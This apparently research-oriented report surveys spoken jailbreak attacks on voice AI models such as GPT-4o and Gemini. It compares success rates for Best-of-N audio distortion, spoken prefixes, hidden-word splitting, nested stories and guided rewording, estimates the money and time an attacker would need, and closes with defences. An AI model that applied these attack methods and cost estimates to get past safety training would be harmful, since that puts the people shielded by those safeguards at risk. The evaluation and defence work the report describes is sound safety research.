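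A company can also update its model partway through a test. If $p$ stays at 0.0005, the chance of success within 7,200 attempts is 97%. If an update halfway through cuts $p$ to a tenth of that, the chance falls to 86%. On a graph, the update could look like a natural levelling-off. An update after the test is a bigger problem for forecasts, because the fitted values describe a model that customers no longer use. Forecasts for GPT-Live-1 or Gemini 3.8 Live therefore require tests of those models, rather than values of $a$ and $b$ from the 2024 models.

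## Other spoken attacks on GPT-4o and Gemini, and how far their results compare

Besides randomly distorting the audio of a request, an attacker can add words, rewrite the request or deliver it in a different tone. On versions of GPT-4o and Gemini from 2024 and early 2025, changing the words often worked in far fewer attempts than distorting the sound, while changing only the tone had little effect. Published success rates for spoken attacks on Gemini 2.0 Flash range from 0.4% to 98%, partly because the attacks differ in strength and partly because each team ran its tests differently.

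### Spoken prefixes

Hughes and colleagues put a spoken prefix before each request and then ran Best-of-N on the whole recording. They used the same prefix for every request to a given model.

| Model (2024) | Best-of-N alone, 6,000 attempts | With a prefix, 6,000 attempts | Attempts needed with a prefix to match Best-of-N alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.1% | 87.4% | 31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.4% | 94.3% | 24 |

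This test was not run on GPT-4o's audio service because of the cost. With typed requests to GPT-4o, adding a prefix raised the attack's success rate from 86.2% to 96.9%, and the attack with the prefix reached 86.2% in 149 attempts.

The researchers found the spoken prefixes by an automated search. GPT-4o wrote a candidate prefix, the target model responded to four harmful requests that began with it, and a judge counted the successes. GPT-4o then revised the prefix using its earlier attempts and their scores, for up to 30 rounds. This gradient-free search over words succeeded where the same team's searches over distortions had failed. The only feedback was a success rate on four requests, so much of the improvement probably came from what GPT-4o already knew about persuasive wording.

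The 31 and 24 attempts don't include this search. A full run of 30 rounds takes 120 queries to the target, and the team collected 164 prefixes that each worked on at least three of their four test requests. Trying all 164 on 159 requests takes about 26,000 queries per model. That is 164 queries per request, still far below 6,000, and an attacker could reuse the best prefix on new requests.

The prefixes also worked without any distortion, especially on Gemini 1.5 Flash:

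| Model | Average prefix, spoken | Average prefix, typed | Best prefix, spoken | Best prefix, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 33.8% | 5.4% | 76.7% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.8% | 1.4% | 34.0% | 9.4% |

On Flash, 161 of the 164 prefixes worked better as speech than as text. Training the model to refuse such prefixes in writing apparently carried over poorly to speech. The comparison may favour speech, though, because some prefixes came from searches that used audio.

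On Flash, the best spoken prefix alone had a 76.7% success rate, higher than that of 6,000 distorted recordings without a prefix. Yet the combined attack, which added distortion to a prefix, needed 24 attempts to reach 70.4%. Distortion may have made the prefix harder to follow, so that a typical distorted attempt did worse than a clean one. The combined attack may also have used a weaker prefix, or the 76.7% may include responses wrongly counted as successes that human reviewers would have removed. In any of these cases, the prefix seems to account for most of the success on Flash. On Pro, the best prefix alone reached only 34.0%, so repeated sampling contributed much more.

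### Hiding part of the request

Gemini 1.5 Pro rarely answered harmful questions that were simply spoken aloud. In *Audio Is the Achilles’ Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) asked it 350 such questions in a synthetic voice, five times each, and ran the test three times. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 0.44% of the replies as harmful, and 1.81% of the questions received at least one harmful reply.

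Yang and colleagues then designed an attack that hides harmful words by breaking them into pieces in the audio. A written prompt contains the rest of the question and an instruction to put the words back together before answering. This attack succeeded 70.67% of the time on a refined version of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The plain questions, which succeeded 1.81% of the time, came from a different set, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

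Peng and colleagues later compared plain speech with the hidden-word attack on the same 246 requests, with one attempt at each. The hidden-word attack raised the success rate from 3.3% to 34.6% on the December 2024 preview of GPT-4o's audio model, and from 5.7% to 93.9% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. A person had to choose the word to hide in each request. The attack also needs a service that accepts text and audio together, so someone speaking to a voice assistant couldn't use it in this form.

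This attack can only work on a model that can reassemble the word. It succeeded on 0.8% of requests to SpeechGPT and 5.7% to Spirit LM, two open models that had answered 20.7% and 27.2% of the plain spoken requests. SpeechGPT probably failed to understand the question, though Peng and colleagues describe its result as partial resistance. A low success rate can therefore reflect a model's limited ability as well as its safety.

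### Storytelling and tone of voice

*Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest published success rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 98.26% on the 520 requests in AdvBench. The attack rewrites each request over 30 rounds with the help of a second language model and chooses among speaking styles. The same attack in an ordinary synthetic voice reached 89.61%, so choosing among styles added about 9 points, or 45 requests, although the abstract credits a narrative style of speech for the result. On GPT-4o's Realtime API, choosing among styles raised the rate from 89.03% to 95.00%.

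Some of that gain may come from extra queries. Yu and colleagues kept the highest-scoring style in each round, which seems to require testing several styles per round. They say both versions of the attack had the same budget, but they count it in rounds, and a round that tests several styles would use more queries.

In a much cleaner test of tone from the same paper, the researchers read 300 plain harmful requests aloud in a neutral voice and then in an urgent one. The success rate rose from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini and from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o, or about four more successful requests on Gemini and two more on GPT-4o. The paper describes this as an increase of up to 30%, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

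Tone affected GPT-4o more when the request was set inside a story. Yu and colleagues used nested stories, where a character in one story tells another, and the harmful question appears in an inner one. They read these aloud in a neutral voice and in five styles, such as commanding or friendly, and tested them on three sets of requests.

| Model | Neutral voice, average | Five styles, range of averages |
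|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 48.1% | 53.6% to 56.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.3% | 84.8% to 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (open) | 61.5% | 74.4% to 76.6% |

The paper reports that styled speech adds 10 to 20 points on average across the models, but only Qwen2.5-Omni gained that much. On Gemini, three of the five styles did slightly worse than the neutral voice. The paper also gives two rates, 84.0% and 88.0%, for what appears to be the same neutral-voice test on Gemini. This four-point gap is larger than the average gain from any style on that model.

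A small test with human speakers supports the same conclusion but does not settle the question. On both GPT-4o and Gemini, a commanding tone succeeded on two more of the 20 requests than a plain reading did. Tone probably helps an attacker somewhat on GPT-4o, but the wording accounts for most of the success on both models.

### Nine tests on the same requests

Peng and colleagues tested different attacks with the same 246 requests, judge and models, so their results are the easiest to compare. The table shows their results for speech on the December 2024 preview of GPT-4o's audio model and on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

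| Attack | Attempts per request | GPT-4o audio | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 1 | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Fixed audio edits | 18 | 5.7% | 9.3% |
| Examples of other harmful answers | 3 | 3.7% | 66.3% |
| One role-play template | 1 | 5.7% | 72.4% |
| Nested story | 1 | 24.8% | 31.7% |
| Hidden word | 1 | 34.6% | 93.9% |
| Best-of-N | up to 600 | 65.4% | 97.6% |
| Persuasive rewording | up to 40 | 82.9% | 83.7% |
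| Rewording guided by replies | up to 30 | 91.1% | 95.1% |

GPT-4o resisted most of the single-attempt attacks much better than Gemini. The difference almost disappears in the last two rows, where the attacker can reword a request dozens of times. A single-attempt test would therefore greatly overstate GPT-4o's advantage against an attacker who keeps trying.

On GPT-4o, 40 persuasive rewordings succeeded on more requests than 600 random distortions, but on Gemini the distortions succeeded on more. Persuasion also succeeded on 74.4% of typed requests to GPT-4o and 77.6% to Gemini, so speech added only 6 to 9 percentage points.

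Some other attacks on Gemini worked much better when spoken. The role-play template succeeded on 12.2% of typed requests and 72.4% of spoken ones, and the success rate of the attack using examples of harmful answers rose from 0% to 66.3%. Chen and colleagues had found that most text jailbreaks became less effective when read aloud to speech-native models, so Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception for at least these two attacks.

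Small changes in an attack's design can also greatly change its success rate. The spoken attack succeeded on 1.2% of requests to Gemini when it included one example of a harmful answer, 65.9% with two examples, and 0.4% with three. Peng and colleagues attribute the general decline at three examples to the length of the recordings, which averaged five and a half minutes. Testing with only one example, or only three, would have made Gemini appear safe from this attack.

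The fixed edits, such as changes in speed and added noise, came from *Jailbreak-AudioBench*. In that study's own test, combining edits raised success on GPT-4o's audio model from 0.7% to 8.4%, so both teams found only a modest effect. Ordinary differences between speakers mattered even less. Success with plain requests stayed between 3.2% and 4.1% on GPT-4o and between 4.1% and 8.1% on Gemini across three accents, male and female voices, three other speech synthesisers and six human speakers. Translation into nine other languages had a larger effect, and rates ranged from 1.2% to 7.7% on GPT-4o and from 0.4% to 12.6% on Gemini.

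The Best-of-N figures are less certain than the others in the table. The attack succeeded on 97.6% of requests to Gemini 2.0 Flash within 600 attempts, compared with 71% for Gemini 1.5 Flash after 7,200 attempts in the original experiment. The newer model may have been easier to attack, but Peng and colleagues used an automatic judge, and people checked only a sample of its verdicts.

The reviewers disagreed with the judge on three of the 180 replies in that sample, which is good evidence for the single-attempt results. But the sample was spread over 12 models and nine tests, so it included only about one successful Best-of-N reply per model. Even rare judging errors could also inflate the Best-of-N rates, because each request allowed up to 600 attempts.

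### Success and processing time

Peng and colleagues also measured how long each attack took, including the time to prepare the audio. Attacks with an average success rate above 60% generally needed at least 100 seconds per request, while attacks that took about 10 seconds succeeded roughly 40% of the time. They conclude that the slower attacks are impractical.

That conclusion is too strong if the attacker wants only one dangerous answer and can wait two minutes for it. It makes more sense if the attacker has thousands of requests or must succeed during a live conversation.

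When the slower attacks succeeded, they usually did so well before reaching their limits. Averaged over the 12 models, a successful attack took 4.3 rounds of guided rewording, 12.7 persuasive rewordings or 57.7 random distortions. Rewording used far fewer queries to the target than distortion, but a language model had to write each new version and a synthesiser had to read it aloud.

The timings understate how long hard requests take, because timing stopped at the first success and requests that never succeeded were left out. They also average commercial services with ten open models run on the researchers' own hardware. The fixed edits were among the fast attacks and succeeded on 54.2% of requests on average, but on fewer than 10% for either commercial model. The hidden-word attack on Gemini is the best evidence that a fast attack can also work on a commercial system.

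### Replaying the 2024 voice jailbreaks

Between February and June 2025, *AHELM* replayed Shen and colleagues' spoken jailbreaks, with one attempt per recording at temperature 0. The December 2024 preview of GPT-4o's audio model refused 99.4% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the reported percentages are consistent with a set of 180 recordings, which would mean GPT-4o failed to refuse only one.

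If OpenAI patched this weakness, as *AHELM* suggests, the fix was probably not specific to audio. Three cascades that passed a transcript to a November 2024 version of GPT-4o's text model refused 97.8% to 98.9% of the time. Better safety training on text could explain the improvement, and would also fit the evidence that Shen and colleagues originally tested a cascade.

Peng and colleagues tested the same preview of GPT-4o's audio model, and guided rewording succeeded on 91.1% of requests. So a model that refuses almost every known jailbreak can still be easy to break with new ones.

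The benchmark checks whether the model refused, and some of its questions are fairly mild, such as the paper's example, which asks how to remove watermarks from copyrighted images. Gemini's lower refusal rate therefore doesn't mean that 46.7% of the recordings got it to give harmful help.

### Why one ranking would mislead

Two of the studies tried the same two attacks on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so comparing their results can show how much the testing method matters. Yu and colleagues' results in the table are for AdvBench with an ordinary synthetic voice.

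| Attack and model | Peng and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nested story, typed, GPT-4o | 2.0% | 44.4% |
| Nested story, typed, Gemini | 15.0% | 86.2% |
| Nested story, spoken, GPT-4o | 24.8% | 48.1% |
| Nested story, spoken, Gemini | 31.7% | 84.0% |
| Guided rewording, spoken, GPT-4o | 91.1% | 89.0% |
| Guided rewording, spoken, Gemini | 95.1% | 89.6% |

The teams' results agree closely on guided rewording, but their rates for the typed story on Gemini differ by 71 points. Both teams used GPT-4o as the judge but gave it different grading instructions, and a story is hard to grade because a character may describe a crime without giving any usable detail. The teams also used different requests, model settings and services for reaching GPT-4o. The published rates don't show how much each difference contributed. The results for guided rewording may agree more closely simply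 because it succeeds on nearly everything, which leaves little room for them to differ.

The main studies differ in several other ways:

| Study | Requests | Attempts per request | Judge | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues, prefixes | 159 | up to 6,000 | GPT-4o, then people | replies with any relevant harmful information |
| Yang and colleagues, plain speech | 350 | 5 | Llama Guard 3 | replies flagged as harmful |
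| Peng and colleagues | 246 | 1 to 600 | GPT-4o | replies that score 4 or 5 out of 5 for harm |
| Yu and colleagues | 520, 300 and 100 | 1, or 30 rounds | GPT-4o | harmful replies that break OpenAI's policies |
| *AHELM* | probably 180 | 1 | a language model | refusals |

More attempts raise the success rate even when nothing else changes. A count of attempts can also leave out most of the work. For example, 31 attempts with the prefixes matched the success rate of 6,000 without them, but finding the prefixes took a separate search.

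The choice of requests matters because some kinds of harmful output are much easier to obtain. Peng and colleagues averaged each request's success rate across all their models and attacks. A request for a hateful political speech succeeded 18% of the time, while one for a fake news story meant to cause panic succeeded 67% of the time. A benchmark with more requests for misinformation would make every model look less safe.

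Hughes and colleagues turned off Google's optional safety filter, while Yang and colleagues seem to have left it on, since they partly credit an explicit safety filter for Gemini 1.5 Pro's low rate on plain questions. The two teams' figures for that model may therefore describe different systems.

Refusal rates and harmful-reply rates can't be compared directly either. Peng and colleagues noticed that Gemini 2.0 Flash often answered "Sure" or offered to help, then gave no further information. A test that counts refusals would treat such a reply as a safety failure, but a judge looking for harmful content should not. The model might still help later in the conversation, which single-turn tests would miss.

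Versions of the same model can behave differently. In the *AHELM* tests, the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 51.1% of the old voice jailbreaks, while the September 2024 version refused 26.1%. All the commercial models in these five studies date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so their rates can't be applied to GPT-Live-1 or Gemini 3.8 Live.

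## Prices, rate limits and the time real-time voice takes

At OpenAI's prices in early December 2026, one short attempt on GPT-Live-1 costs about 1.5 cents, including an automatic judge. A harmful answer therefore costs about 16 cents on average if one attempt in ten succeeds, and about $1,550 if one in 100,000 does. Rate limits do little to slow an attack on a single request, but both prices and limits have cut short academic tests that cover many requests.

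### Tokens and minutes

OpenAI charges for voice on its Realtime API by the audio token, a short unit of sound. According to OpenAI's guide to voice costs, a second of the user's speech is 10 tokens and a second of the model's speech is 20. In OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gpt-realtime-2.1 costs $32 per million audio tokens for input and $64 per million for output. A minute of the user's speech therefore costs 1.9 cents, and a minute of the model's speech costs 7.7 cents. The smaller gpt-realtime-2.1-mini costs a little under a third as much.

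The Realtime API also charges for the whole conversation again at every turn. If a tester makes ten attempts in one session, each with a 4-second question and a 10-second reply, the tenth turn includes 2,160 extra tokens from the nine earlier exchanges, which cost 6.9 cents at the full rate. OpenAI discounts repeated input when it can reuse earlier processing, which would bring this below a tenth of a cent, but it doesn't guarantee the discount. Starting a new session for each attempt avoids the extra charge and, more importantly, keeps the attempts independent, because earlier refusals would otherwise be part of the model's input.

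OpenAI charges 5 cents a minute for an active GPT-Live session, counted by the second, and 2 cents a minute on standby. The active rate applies whether the user is speaking, the model is speaking or both are silent. Work that GPT-Live passes to a separate text model costs extra. In OpenAI's example, a 90-second conversation costs 7.5 cents for the voice session and 2 cents for the other model and its tools.

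OpenAI charges for 15 seconds upfront when a developer opens a session over WebRTC, the connection method it recommends, and credits those seconds against the session's running time. A 9-second session would therefore cost as much as a 15-second one.

Google's voice prices are lower, at least for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a preview model that preceded Gemini 3.8 Live. Audio input costs half a cent per minute and audio output costs 1.8 cents per minute. A 4-second question with a 10-second reply would cost about a third of a cent, roughly a quarter of the price on GPT-Live. Google also offers this model on a free tier, where it uses customers' data to improve its products and only the rate limits restrict how much someone can test.

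### Realtime API prices since October 2024

OpenAI launched the Realtime API in October 2024 at $100 per million audio input tokens and $200 per million audio output tokens. It cut these prices by 60% in December 2024 and by another 20% in August 2025, when it released gpt-realtime. OpenAI's *gpt-realtime* lists the August 2025 prices, and gpt-realtime-2.1 still costs the same.

| Date | Input, per million audio tokens | Output, per million audio tokens | 4-second question and 10-second reply |
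|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $100 | $200 | 4.4 cents |
| December 2024 | $40 | $80 | 1.8 cents |
| August 2025 | $32 | $64 | 1.4 cents |
| December 2026 | $32 | $64 | 1.4 cents |

The last column leaves out text tokens, which add less than a tenth of a cent. The same attempt on GPT-Live takes about 15 seconds if the model pauses for a second before replying, and costs 1.25 cents. The switch from billing by token to billing by minute therefore made little difference to the price of a short exchange.

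An attacker with a fixed budget can now make about three times as many attempts through the Realtime API as in October 2024. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.3, tripling the attempts would raise a success rate of 59% to about 69%. This estimate assumes the model is no safer than before, which is unlikely after two years of new releases.

### Requests per minute and sessions at once

GPT-Live has a different kind of rate limit from the Realtime API. OpenAI limits how many GPT-Live sessions a customer can run at once and charges by duration, according to the model's documentation page, *GPT-Live 1*. In autumn 2026 the limit ranged from 25 sessions on the lowest paid tier to 500 on the highest, and free accounts had no access.

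A limit on simultaneous sessions also limits attempts per hour, because each session runs at the speed of speech. In its connection guide, OpenAI tells developers to send audio at the speed it was recorded, since sending a whole file at once doesn't simulate a live microphone. If each attempt takes 15 seconds, one session allows at most 240 attempts an hour, and 25 sessions allow at most 6,000.

The Realtime API instead limits requests and tokens per minute. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Realtime-1.5*, the lowest paid tier allows 400 requests and 200,000 tokens a minute, and the highest allows 20,000 requests and 15 million tokens. A short attempt uses fewer than 300 tokens, so a tester would reach the request limit first in every tier. OpenAI automatically raises a customer's limits as their usage and spending increase.

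Google limits both sessions and tokens. Google Cloud's *Start and manage live sessions* lists a default limit of 1,000 simultaneous sessions per project for gemini-live-2.5-flash-native-audio. For Gemini 3.8 Live, customers have to check their quota in their account console. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, says the Live API also has a limit on tokens per minute.

For each limit, the table shows the minimum time needed to make 7,200 attempts, the budget that Hughes and colleagues used for each request. These times are based on 15 seconds per attempt and no delay between sessions.

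| Model and customer | Limit | Time for 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1, lowest paid tier | 25 sessions at once | 72 minutes |
| GPT-Live-1, highest tier | 500 sessions at once | about 4 minutes |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5, lowest paid tier | 400 requests a minute | 18 minutes |
| gpt-realtime, lowest paid tier under older limits | 1,000 requests a day | just over 7 days |
| gemini-live-2.5-flash-native-audio, default | 1,000 sessions at once | about 2 minutes |

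The daily cap of 1,000 requests is by far the strictest limit in the table. Repeating the Best-of-N study's attacks on all 159 harmful requests would take up to three years under that cap. OpenAI applied it only to its lowest paid tier, and its newer page for GPT-Realtime-1.5 lists no daily cap.

Limits on session length matter less for this kind of attack. Google ends audio-only sessions after 15 minutes unless the developer turns on compression of the conversation history, and a single connection lasts about 10 minutes. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* lists a duration limit as one reason a session can end, but gives no figure. A 15-second attempt would finish well within these limits. The limits could interrupt an attack that builds up over a long conversation, although Google lets developers resume a session on a new connection.

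### How prices and limits have constrained researchers

Hughes and colleagues tested spoken prefixes with Best-of-N on both Gemini 1.5 models but skipped GPT-4o's audio service because of the cost of the Realtime API. They published in early December 2024, just before the API's first price cut.

Cost was a problem because, by a rough estimate, testing 159 requests with 6,000 attempts at each could have cost $80,000. The estimate assumes a prefix like one printed in the paper, which is about 100 words long and would take about 40 seconds to say. At the October 2024 price, processing that audio would have added 4 cents to each attempt, nearly doubling the price of a short exchange. The total would probably have been much lower because most runs would have stopped early, but the researchers couldn't know how much lower before they ran the test.

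Rate limits restricted at least some of the GPT-4o audio tests to 74 of the 159 requests, even though OpenAI staff helped the researchers.

The main GPT-4o experiment would also have been expensive at the list price. About 29% of requests never succeeded, and each of these used all 7,200 attempts. If the average attempt had a 4-second question and a 10-second reply, these failures alone would have cost about $7,000 if the experiment used 74 requests in total, or $15,000 if it used 159. The price the team paid is unclear.

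Because of cost, the team also reshuffled the attempts from a single run instead of repeating the whole attack, and *Jailbreak-AudioBench* kept its GPT-4o test small. Published results on commercial voice models are therefore less precise than those on open models, which researchers can run on their own hardware as often as they like.

### How many attempts an attacker should expect to make

An attacker who stops at the first success often uses only a small part of the query budget. Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds and $N$ the budget. The attacker makes attempt $k$ only if the previous $k-1$ attempts all failed, which has probability $(1-p)^{k-1}$. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of attempts:

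$$\mathbb{E}[\text{attempts}] = \sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-p)^{k-1} = \frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}$$

If the budget $N$ is much larger than $1/p$, the expected number is close to $1/p$, because the attacker almost always succeeds before the budget runs out. If $N$ is much smaller than $1/p$, nearly every run fails and uses the whole budget, so the expected number is close to $N$.

With a budget of 7,200 attempts, the easy, hard and very hard requests from the earlier example ($p$ = 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001) use about 10, 1,000 and 6,950 attempts on average. The very hard request is 100 times harder than the hard one but uses only seven times as many attempts, because the budget usually runs out before an attempt succeeds.

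### The cost in money and hours

The next table converts these numbers to GPT-Live's prices. It assumes a new session for each attempt, with a 4-second question, a 1-second pause and a 10-second reply, so each attempt costs 1.25 cents. The judge is gpt-6.2-sol, a text model that costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If it reads 1,000 tokens of instructions and transcript and writes 100, each verdict costs 0.3 cents.

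| Chance per attempt | Expected attempts | Voice | Judge | Total | Time with 1 session | Time with 25 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | $0.13 | $0.03 | $0.16 | 2.5 minutes | under a minute |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | $12.50 | $3.00 | $15.50 | 4.2 hours | 10 minutes |
| 0.00001 | 6,950 | $87 | $21 | $108 | 29 hours | 70 minutes |

The third row is the cost of trying, and the attempt will probably fail. Only about 7% of runs on the very hard request succeed within 7,200 attempts. To find the average cost of a success, let $c$ be the cost of one attempt and divide the expected cost of a run by its chance of success:

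$$\frac{c\,\big[1-(1-p)^N\big]/p}{1-(1-p)^N} = \frac{c}{p}$$

A smaller budget makes each run cheaper but also less likely to succeed, so the average cost per success stays the same. At 1.55 cents per attempt, a success costs about 16 cents on the easy request, $15.50 on the hard one and $1,550 on the very hard one.

Running 25 sessions at once saves time but wastes a little money, because up to 24 other attempts may be in progress when one succeeds. Those attempts would add at most about 37 cents, which would more than triple the cost of the easy request but hardly change the cost of the other requests.

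The length of the reply matters more. Most attempts end in a refusal, which is usually brief, so 10 seconds is a reasonable average. If the model spoke for 30 seconds each time, the voice cost and the time would more than double. A successful answer would usually run longer than 10 seconds, but the attacker pays for it only once, and two minutes of speech costs 10 cents.

These figures also exclude the cost of the separate text model that GPT-Live uses for harder questions. If that model added 2 cents to every attempt, as it did in OpenAI's example conversation, the total cost would more than double. GPT-Live may not pass on questions it refuses immediately, so the actual cost probably depends on how it divides the work between the two models.

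A cheaper judge would save up to a fifth of the total. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed gpt-6-luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, so the same verdict would cost about a hundredth of a cent. But a weaker judge may make more mistakes, so people would have to review more replies. None of these estimates include their time.

### A full evaluation, and the comparison with text

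Suppose a researcher tests 159 requests, divided evenly among the three levels of difficulty. With up to 7,200 attempts per request, the expected success rate is 69%, close to the 71% reported for GPT-4o in the Best-of-N study. The test would take about 422,000 attempts and 70 hours with 25 sessions, and it would cost about $6,500. The 53 very hard requests would account for 87% of the cost, and only about four of them would succeed.

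Hughes and colleagues published costs only for typed text. The figures include both the target model and the judge.

| Attempts per request, typed text | GPT-4o success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49% | $8.66 |
| 1,000 | 74% | $86.60 |
| 7,200 | 87% | $623.52 |

The paper doesn't state whether each cost covers one request or all 159, but only the second reading makes sense. If $8.66 covered 100 attempts at a single request, each attempt would cost 8.7 cents. That would buy more than 1,000 words of output even from gpt-6-astra, which now costs $50 per million output tokens, but a typical refusal is only a sentence or two. If it covered 100 attempts at each of the 159 requests, each attempt would cost about a twentieth of a cent, which is plausible for a short text exchange.

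The costs rise in almost exact proportion to the number of attempts, so they seem to cover every planned attempt, even when an earlier one succeeded. Judging by the success rates in the same table, stopping at the first success would have avoided roughly three-quarters of the 7,200 attempts per request. The actual cost for GPT-4o may therefore have been closer to $160 than to $624.

Without early stopping, the same 1.14 million attempts on GPT-Live would cost about $17,700, or 28 times as much as on the text version of GPT-4o. This compares different models at prices two years apart, so it is only a rough guide to the extra cost of voice. The judge made up 95% of the cost in text tests of cheap models such as GPT-4o mini, but the voice session makes up about 80% of the GPT-Live estimate, so a cheaper judge can't reduce that total by much.

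In the text results, the cost of each additional success also rises quickly. The first 1,000 attempts per request worked on about 118 of the 159 requests, at an average cost of 73 cents per success. The next 6,200 attempts per request worked on only about 21 more, at $26 per success.

### Whom the price deters

Attackers don't know in advance how hard a request will be, so they have to decide how much money to risk. The table shows the chance of success for several budgets, at 1.55 cents per attempt.

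| Amount the attacker will spend | Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 64 | 99.9% | 6% | 0.06% |
| $10 | 645 | 100% | 48% | 0.6% |
| $100 | 6,450 | 100% | 99.8% | 6% |
| $1,000 | 64,500 | 100% | 100% | 48% |

The price would hardly matter to someone who wants one fairly easy answer. A person attacking by hand wouldn't need to pay a judge, because they could listen to the replies themselves. Price could deter a casual attacker from trying the very hard request, but not a criminal group or a government that expects the answer to be worth more than a few thousand dollars. Changing the words can also reduce the number of attempts. On Gemini 1.5, spoken prefixes cut it from thousands to dozens.

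No tests of GPT-Live-1 or Gemini 3.8 Live have been published, so it is unknown which column best describes the requests that matter most. If a provider made each attempt at a request ten times less likely to succeed, the average cost of a success would rise tenfold. Raising prices tenfold would have the same effect on attackers, but legitimate customers would also pay ten times as much. A provider can also stop an attack before the attacker runs out of money, for example by closing the account.

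Price is a bigger obstacle for a tester who wants to show that a model is safe than for an attacker, who can stop after one success. To be 95% confident that $p$ is below 0.00001 for one request, the tester needs about 300,000 failed attempts in a row, which would cost about $4,600. Testing all 159 requests this way would cost about $740,000.

A cheaper option is to make fewer attempts at each request and forecast the results of the rest. One hundred attempts at each of the 159 requests would cost about $250 on GPT-Live and take less than three hours with 25 parallel sessions. SABER can make a forecast from that much data, but someone would first have to pay for a longer audio test to check that its forecasts hold for speech as well as text.

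## Defences that lower the odds per attempt or limit the attempts

A provider can lower the per-attempt success probability, p, with safety training, classifiers and audio clean-up, or reduce the number of attempts, N, by detecting repeated requests and slowing or closing accounts. Tests on open models show that several of these measures work well against attacks not designed to evade them, but much less well against attackers who adapt. Their effect on current commercial voice models is unknown.

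### What a tenfold cut is worth

The table shows how often an attacker would succeed under different defences for the easy, hard and very hard requests from the earlier example. The column headings give the value of p before any defence.

| Defence | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.00001 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, 7,200 attempts | 100% | 99.9% | 7% | 69% |
| p cut tenfold | 100% | 51% | 0.7% | 51% |
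| N cut tenfold, to 720 | 100% | 51% | 0.7% | 51% |
| Both cut tenfold | 99.9% | 7% | 0.07% | 36% |
| Account closed after 20 attempts | 88% | 2% | 0.02% | 30% |

The two tenfold cuts have the same effect because, when p is small, the chance of success depends almost entirely on p multiplied by N. Neither cut protects the easy request. Closing the account after 20 attempts almost eliminates success on the hard request, but the easy request still succeeds most of the time.

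Real defences lower p more for some requests than for others. Suppose 100 requests each have a p of 1%. One defence lowers p to 0.1% for all of them, while another blocks 90 completely and has no effect on the other 10. Both let through 0.1% of attempts on average, so a test with one attempt per request can't distinguish them. After 7,200 attempts per request, the first defence has failed on nearly all 100 requests. The second has failed on only 10, but an attacker who wants one of those 10 will usually succeed within a few hundred attempts.

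Zhang and colleagues found both patterns in text defences for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. SAGE, which instructs the model to assess a request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of attempts, while Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier, stopped 95.6%. Yet SAGE failed at least once on 12 requests and Llama Guard on 10. SAGE's failures, about 20 in total, were spread thinly over the 12 requests, so further attempts would probably have broken more. Llama Guard let through up to 440 attempts, all on 10 requests that an attacker could break easily.

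### Safety training and audio clean-up

The best evidence on how well safety training resists Best-of-N comes from text. Circuit breakers, which interrupt harmful processing, made the attack less successful but did not stop it. Hughes and colleagues made up to 10,000 attempts per request on a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers and succeeded on 52% of requests, compared with 94% for Llama 3.1 8B without them. They also succeeded on 67% of requests to Cygnet, a model that the security company Gray Swan protects with circuit breakers and other, undisclosed defences, though they first had to adjust the system prompt.

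In their study of ten open models, Feng and colleagues survey several kinds of safety training for speech. Some researchers retrain a model on recordings designed to defeat it. Others generate artificial versions of the internal signals that harmful audio would produce, so they do not need a large collection of harmful recordings. A third group leaves the model's weights unchanged and shifts its internal state towards refusal while it replies. A provider could use any of these methods on its own model, although retraining is expensive.

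Audio clean-up changes the recording before the model receives it. Some researchers add random noise to disrupt sounds that an attacker has optimised against the model. This is a sensible defence when the attack depends on fine details of the waveform, but it is less promising against random distortion. Successful Best-of-N recordings are fragile too, but the attacker doesn't rely on any one of them. Adding noise only replaces one random version of the request with another, so the average chance of success may barely change.

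Clean-up should help more if it removes variation, for example by restoring a standard speed and volume and stripping out background sound, but this can be difficult. Zhang and colleagues standardised the capitals, spacing and character codes in typed requests, hoping to turn the many variants that Best-of-N produces back into the same text, but none of the variants matched. OpenAI may already have been filtering GPT-4o's incoming audio in 2024, but Best-of-N still succeeded on most requests.

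### An audio guard and a defensive prompt

Feng and colleagues ran the most direct test of defences against Best-of-N on speech. All ten of their models were open, so the results don't describe any commercial system. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and converted them to synthetic speech. One version of Best-of-N varied the speaking style and language, and the other processed the signal. Both allowed 20 attempts per request.

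They tested two defences. VoiceShield, a classifier built on OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser, checks each recording before the model receives it. The other was a defensive system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies every request. The table gives averages over the ten models.

| | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Success on harmful requests** | | | |
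| Plain request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Text jailbreak read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Role-play story | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request placed among harmless tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Best-of-N, speaking style | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Best-of-N, signal | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
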